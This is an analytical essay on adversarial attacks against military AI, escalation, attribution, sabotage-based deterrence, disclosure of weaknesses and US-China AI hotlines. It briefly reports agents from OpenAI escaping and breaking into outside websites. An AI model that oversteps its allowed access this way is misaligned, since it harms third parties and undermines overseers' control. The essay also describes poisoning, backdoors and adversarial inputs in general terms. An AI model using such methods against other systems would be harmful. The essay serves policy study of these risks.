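A government whose AI starts giving wrong answers has to decide whether an opponent caused them and whether to retaliate, long before lawyers agree whether anyone broke the law. The Atlantic Council, following a common definition, describes escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one side considers significant. The risk of escalation depends partly on what each government thinks its rivals are preparing.

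### What states have said and funded

American officials mostly talk about defence. Katherine Sutton (2026), the Pentagon's senior official for cyber policy, warned the House Armed Services Committee in April 2026 that adversaries can compromise AI models anywhere in the supply chain, from training data to deployment. She also urged the Pentagon to give its cyber forces advanced AI quickly, partly to defeat hostile cyber operations, but using AI in cyber operations is different from attacking an opponent's AI.

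DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched a programme called GARD in 2019 to develop defences against deceptive inputs. Its later programme, SABER, aims to build a team that can test American battlefield AI by attacking it. According to DARPA, researchers have usually tried such attacks in simulations or in settings far more controlled than a battlefield, and nobody has demonstrated them in operations, so the danger to fielded systems remains largely unknown. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army lieutenant colonel who manages SABER, told DARPA that the least explored question is how an adversary might combine several kinds of attack to cause real harm.

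SABER's purpose is defensive, but its team needs the same tools as an attacker, and a rival government cannot tell from outside whether the team will test only American systems. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would set up a permanent cell in the Pentagon's AI office to monitor and assess adversaries' AI, and what the cell learns could likewise serve defence or attack. The openly offensive proposals, such as Major Conti's plan to poison rivals' models in peacetime, come from individuals and are not policy.

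Less is public about China. Chinese officers and defence academics have written about countering an opponent's AI through its data, algorithms and computing power, but outsiders know these texts mainly through foreign commentary. Articles by officers show what some people in the armed forces are thinking about, but they are weaker evidence than doctrine or a budget. In *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*, a commentary for the European Leadership Network, Saltini (2024) considers it likely that adversaries of the West are already working to undermine military AI. That is a reasonable guess, but it is based on Russia's and China's record in ordinary cyber operations, and the commentary cites no attack on a model.

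### A malfunction or an attack?

RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), which RAND Europe wrote for the British Foreign Office, treats attacks on AI as a threat to strategic stability. Its companion study, *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), defines strategic stability as a condition in which no state believes it can gain a decisive advantage through force, including by striking first. The first report analyses five scenarios of attacks on military systems and critical infrastructure and draws five conclusions. One is that perceived vulnerability alone damages a country's credibility. The others concern the balance between offence and defence, the difficulty of recognising an attack, non-state actors, and nuclear command.

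Recognising an attack is hard because AI systems also fail by themselves. A government that sees a failure has to estimate the chance that an opponent caused it:

P(attack | failure) = ad / (ad + (1 − a)m)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has a 50 percent chance of making the system fail (d), and that the system has a 5 percent chance of failing for ordinary reasons in a given week (m). In quiet times, a government might put the chance that its opponent attacked that week (a) at 1 percent, so a failure has a 9 percent chance of being an attack. In a crisis it might put a at 30 percent, and the same failure would then look 81 percent likely to be an attack. If the government has overestimated its opponent's hostility, it will be too confident that the failure was an attack, and the failure itself won't reveal the mistake.

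If better engineering makes ordinary failures five times rarer (m = 1 percent), there are fewer of them to mistake for attacks, but each failure that does occur is more likely to be an attack. The probability is 34 percent in quiet times and 96 percent in a crisis.

A government that is sure it was attacked may still not know who did it. RAND argues that cheap and widely available methods let non-state groups take part, which makes attribution harder. Saltini adds that breaking an AI system often takes less expertise and money than building one. Both points are stronger for commercial software and infrastructure than for closed military systems. In earlier RAND work, Zhang and colleagues found many attacks meant to hide objects infeasible. This counts against both points and gives reason to doubt the new RAND study's suggestion that adversarial AI may favour the offence. That suggestion is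 more convincing for poisoned data and planted text than for patterns on vehicles.

### When conventional and nuclear systems share parts

RAND's most serious finding concerns armed forces that use the same satellites, radars or communication links for conventional and nuclear operations. Suppose an attacker poisons a model that classifies radar tracks, intending only to hide a few bombers, but the defender also uses those radars to warn of nuclear missiles. The attacker has then weakened the defender's nuclear warning too, perhaps without knowing it. When the defender sees the tampering, it has to consider whether a nuclear strike will follow.

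Saltini describes other ways that fooling a conventional system could lead to a nuclear crisis. Compromised surveillance could give nuclear commanders a false picture of an imminent threat. One side could be tempted to strike first because it fears that deception has given its opponent an advantage. A chain of failures in networked systems could weaken a state's conventional forces so badly that it considers limited nuclear use as a last resort. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that military AI outside nuclear weapon systems can still shorten the time for decisions, and that opaque recommendations can bias a leader towards acting.

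None of these scenarios has happened. The nearest real event is the American military's near-boarding of a Chinese ship, in which an ordinary error brought two nuclear powers close to a confrontation. A deliberate deception could presumably do the same.

### Does it matter that the weapon uses AI?

The Atlantic Council, by contrast, concluded in a 2026 study with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist that the use of AI does not in itself raise or lower the threshold for nuclear war, and that governments respond to the choice of target, the physical damage and the casualties.

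At a workshop in Washington, experts chose among seven responses to a hypothetical fast, lethal attack on the Baltic region by a large number of AI-enabled drones. Most favoured diplomacy and electronic warfare, often together, followed by conventional strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They thought economic sanctions would be useful only in the medium term. They ranked a nuclear explosion designed to destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse as the least likely and most escalatory response, and agreed that using one over NATO territory would be unacceptable. They also considered enemy troops nearby more escalatory than a swarm of AI-powered drones.

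The workshop's Baltic scenario tested how people react to an attack that uses AI, so it provides little evidence about RAND's subject, which is how people react when somebody attacks their AI. The experts also knew from the scenario what had happened, whereas a commander whose surveillance model has been fooled may not know whether there are any drones.

The two studies are therefore closer than their headlines suggest. If governments respond to effects on the ground, an attack that changes what they believe is happening there can provoke a response to something that never happened. The Atlantic Council accepts much of this, warning that speed and opacity make miscalculation more likely, that commanders short of time may rely on compromised outputs, and that outside interference is hard to tell from an accident in a complex system. It differs from RAND mainly in how much of the danger it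 blames on the technology. Its experts considered people the most vulnerable part of military AI, ahead of data and algorithms, because attackers can trick them with targeted messages and because they lose skills as they delegate tasks.

The same experts said the most likely hostile actions against military AI were blinding sensors, spreading misinformation to confuse the algorithms, cutting undersea cables, and spying on suppliers' laboratories. Only the misinformation resembles the crafted inputs common in the research literature. A government that plans mainly for patterns computed to fool a model may be preparing for a less likely attack.

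### Deterrence by sabotage

One proposal would use the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, consider a state that is close to building AI far more capable than any human. The state could use the system to dominate its rivals, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals would have strong reasons to stop the project either way, so each state can expect others to sabotage a bid for dominance.

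Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers, and believe it already describes the position of the leading AI states. The possible responses range from spying and covert cyberattacks on a training run to missile strikes on data centres. To keep the arrangement stable, they want governments to explain to one another how their responses would escalate and to build large data centres away from cities.

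Critics object that states cannot tell when a rival has gone too far. Early-warning satellites detect a missile launch within moments, but a better training method may leave no trace outside the laboratory. A state might therefore strike too late, or strike a harmless project. Supporters can reply that large projects need so much electricity, building space and staff that spies and satellites can find them, and that a threat can deter a rival who is unsure when it will be carried out. Both points are true, but a state that acts on uncertain evidence will sometimes attack a harmless project.

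Sabotage may also only delay a project. A developer whose training run goes wrong can return to an earlier saved copy of the model, and copies of a finished model can survive the loss of a building. Nuclear retaliation deters because no country could recover from it, but a country might accept losing a few months to gain a decisive lead. Supporters can reply that a delay leaves time to negotiate and that the saboteur can escalate. The deterrent then depends on the saboteur's willingness to bomb another nuclear power's territory, which the rival may doubt.

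Hidden poisoning is also hard to use as a threat, because a state can prove it has planted a backdoor in a rival's data only by revealing where to look, and the rival can then retrain its model. If the state reveals nothing, it may deter no one. It could perhaps cite earlier operations as evidence of its skill, but past success does not show that the next attack will work.

If states come to treat sabotage as the normal response, they will also suspect it more often. In the calculation above, this raises the assumed chance of an attack, *a*, in quiet times as well as in a crisis. A research laboratory that loses a month to a software bug might then blame a foreign power. Deterrence by sabotage could therefore discourage a reckless race but make ordinary accidents more dangerous. No state has tested the idea, so how those effects compare is a matter of judgement. The legality of such sabotage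 is also uncertain, for the same reasons that apply to other peacetime sabotage.

### Keeping a weakness secret or disclosing it

A government that discovers how to fool a widely used model can keep the weakness for an attack or tell the developer, who may be able to fix it. Let p be the chance that it gets to use the weakness and G the gain if it does. Let q be the chance that a rival finds and uses it first and L the loss. If disclosure leads to a complete fix, the government should disclose when:

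qL > pG

In an example with invented numbers, keeping a weakness secret gives a government a 20 percent chance of a gain of 10, but also a 10 percent chance that a rival uses the weakness first, for a loss of 30. The expected gain is 2 and the expected loss is 3, so the government should disclose the weakness. Secrecy would be the better choice if the rival's chance were below about 6.7 percent (2/30).

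Disclosure rarely leads to a complete fix. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, reported on a workshop of specialists from industry, universities and government. They note that a repair may require expensive retraining and is sometimes impossible. Developers may then leave a model online with a known weakness. If s is the share of the expected loss that disclosure prevents, the test becomes sqL > pG. The table shows how the decision changes with the assumptions.

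| Situation | Value of keeping the weakness (pG) | Loss that disclosure prevents (sqL) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure leads to a complete fix | 2 | 3 | Disclose |
| Disclosure prevents only half the loss | 2 | 1.5 | Keep |
| Rival is twice as likely to find it first | 2 | 6 | Disclose |
| Government quietly protects its own systems, cutting the loss to 20 | 2 | 2 | Equal |
| Good fallback systems cut the loss to 10 | 2 | 1 | Keep |

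The fourth row deserves the most suspicion. A government that secretly retrains its own models protects its army but leaves hospitals and banks exposed. Whether the calculation still favours disclosure depends on how much weight officials give to other people's losses. If they ignore civilian losses, secrecy will look better than it is, and losses in other countries are even easier to ignore.

There may also be little chance to use a weakness, because many weaknesses in AI are short-lived or specific to one version of a model, as Musser and colleagues point out. There is then less urgency either to fix them or to hoard them. The case for disclosure is strongest when many models share a weakness and a developer can fix it.

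US agencies already use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose unknown software flaws. The process suits a faulty line of code better than an AI model's tendency to misread certain images. Musser and colleagues note that specialists are deeply uncertain about what counts as a vulnerability in an AI system. Unless officials settle that question, an agency could keep a useful weakness secret by arguing that the process does not apply to it.

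### Red lines and hotlines

RAND recommends that governments agree on red lines, decide in advance how they would respond, and open communication channels with competitors. A sensible first red line would prohibit interference with any AI that feeds nuclear warning or command systems. This line would be hard to respect where nuclear and conventional forces share equipment, because an attacker may not know which systems are off limits. A state could publish a list of them, but doing so would also reveal targets to an enemy.

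Two of the Atlantic Council's recommendations are similarly hard to combine. The Council wants NATO members to agree on escalation thresholds and response triggers, and to deter adversaries by keeping sensitive AI systems opaque to them. NATO can do both if it publishes the consequences of an attack and hides the systems, but an opponent that does not know what a system does may cross a threshold by accident. The Council also proposes delegating command authority in advance for emergencies that leave little time. This would prevent paralysis, but an officer with that authority might act on the output of a system that an enemy has fooled.

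The most concrete step so far involves the United States and China. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their Washington summit in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit produced no formal AI agreement. In The Straits Times' article, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the text would define an "incident" and who would staff each end of the channel. A stolen model, an intrusion by AI and a market crash would each require different people.

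The channel might help most in cases like the summer's escapes by OpenAI's agents, which broke into outside websites. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, doubts that either government would know how to assure the other that a similar intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A denial by phone would offer little reassurance, because a guilty government would also deny the attack. Stronger reassurance would need evidence, such as the agent's logs or the order that shut it down, but sharing this evidence could reveal how the system works. A hotline is more useful if officials agree beforehand on what evidence each side will share.

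A hotline also has to stay open during a crisis. China suspended a military hotline with the US in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Contacts remained limited after the two countries agreed to restore the hotline in November 2023. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that US and Chinese defence officials began new talks on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. The Pentagon gave no details of any agreement.

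Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also gives the account of China's state news agency, in which Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control. The Global Times also reported only the general version. Bessent's statement remains an American account until both governments publish the same text. Even a firm rule on human involvement would not protect a decision-maker whose only source of information is an AI system misled by adversarial inputs.

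### Fallbacks, shared reports and secrecy in research

Governments can prepare fallback systems without a rival's consent. RAND recommends recovery plans, the Atlantic Council wants NATO to keep backup systems for passing on information and rehearse using them, and Saltini wants operators to be able to return to manual control when something looks wrong. A fallback gives a commander time to investigate, because losing one AI tool no longer forces an immediate response, and it makes an attack less rewarding. Fallbacks require staff and training that look wasteful in peacetime, and operators can return to manual control only if they still know how to do the work.

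In the table, a government with good fallbacks loses less if a rival strikes first, so it has more reason to keep weaknesses secret. Disclosure rules would have to account for the harm to people who have no fallback.

RAND also proposes sharing information about incidents with allies and reviewing significant attacks afterwards to find their causes. Such reviews would give governments better estimates of how often systems fail for ordinary reasons, which would help them judge whether a failure was a malfunction or an attack. Musser and colleagues recommend similar sharing among organisations that use AI. Companies may fear embarrassment or lawsuits and armies may fear exposing a weakness, so reports will probably reach close allies first and rarely reach rivals.

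Limits on publication are the weakest of these remedies. A government could ask researchers to withhold a working attack on a particular system until its developer has had time to respond, as security researchers often do with software flaws. A ban on publishing methods would be much harder to justify, because the basic techniques have been public for more than a decade, attackers can practise on models that anyone can download, and published attacks have revealed flaws in defences that seemed to work. DARPA has complained that nobody knows how vulnerable fielded systems are, which is a reason for more testing.

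### Rules that also catch protesters and researchers

Laws against deceiving AI could reach people with no hostile aim. A protester who paints her face to confuse police cameras uses the same technique as a soldier hiding from a drone. Artists who run Nightshade on their pictures are poisoning data. Musser and colleagues cite someone who wears sunglasses to avoid face recognition, and ask how anyone could tell a worrying attack from ordinary behaviour. A state that uses AI to watch dissidents could prosecute them under a law written for foreign saboteurs.

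Technical defences raise the same concern. If a city protects its cameras against patterned clothing designed to fool them, burglars will find them harder to evade, but so will journalists meeting sources. The same software may be justified at a border gate but not at a demonstration.

Some attacks can also be used to investigate a system from outside. In membership inference, an outsider studies a model's answers to infer whether a particular record was in its training data. A thief could learn this way that someone appears in a hospital's database, but a patient could also use the method to show that a company trained on her records without permission. Researchers send altered inputs to lending or hiring software to see whether it treats groups differently. A law that banned all unauthorised probing would let each company decide who may examine its product.

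Musser and colleagues' workshop, held in July 2022, recommended against changing anti-hacking laws "at this time" to cover attacks on AI specifically. Since then, millions of people have given language models access to their e-mail and files, so the recommendation should be reconsidered. Caution about extending the laws still makes sense for inputs that only fool a sensor, since painting one's face does not involve breaking into a computer. Text that makes someone's AI assistant delete files causes the kind of harm that computer-crime law already addresses, so prosecutors may not need a new offence.

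A narrower rule could look at the harm caused or intended, and protect good-faith research, artists defending their work and people avoiding surveillance. A spy could still pose as a researcher, and a prosecutor would have to prove that the spy meant harm, which is harder than proving that he fooled a camera. For companies that sell defences, the commercial spyware trade offers a model, because campaigners there have pressed governments and suppliers to consider a customer's human rights record before a sale.
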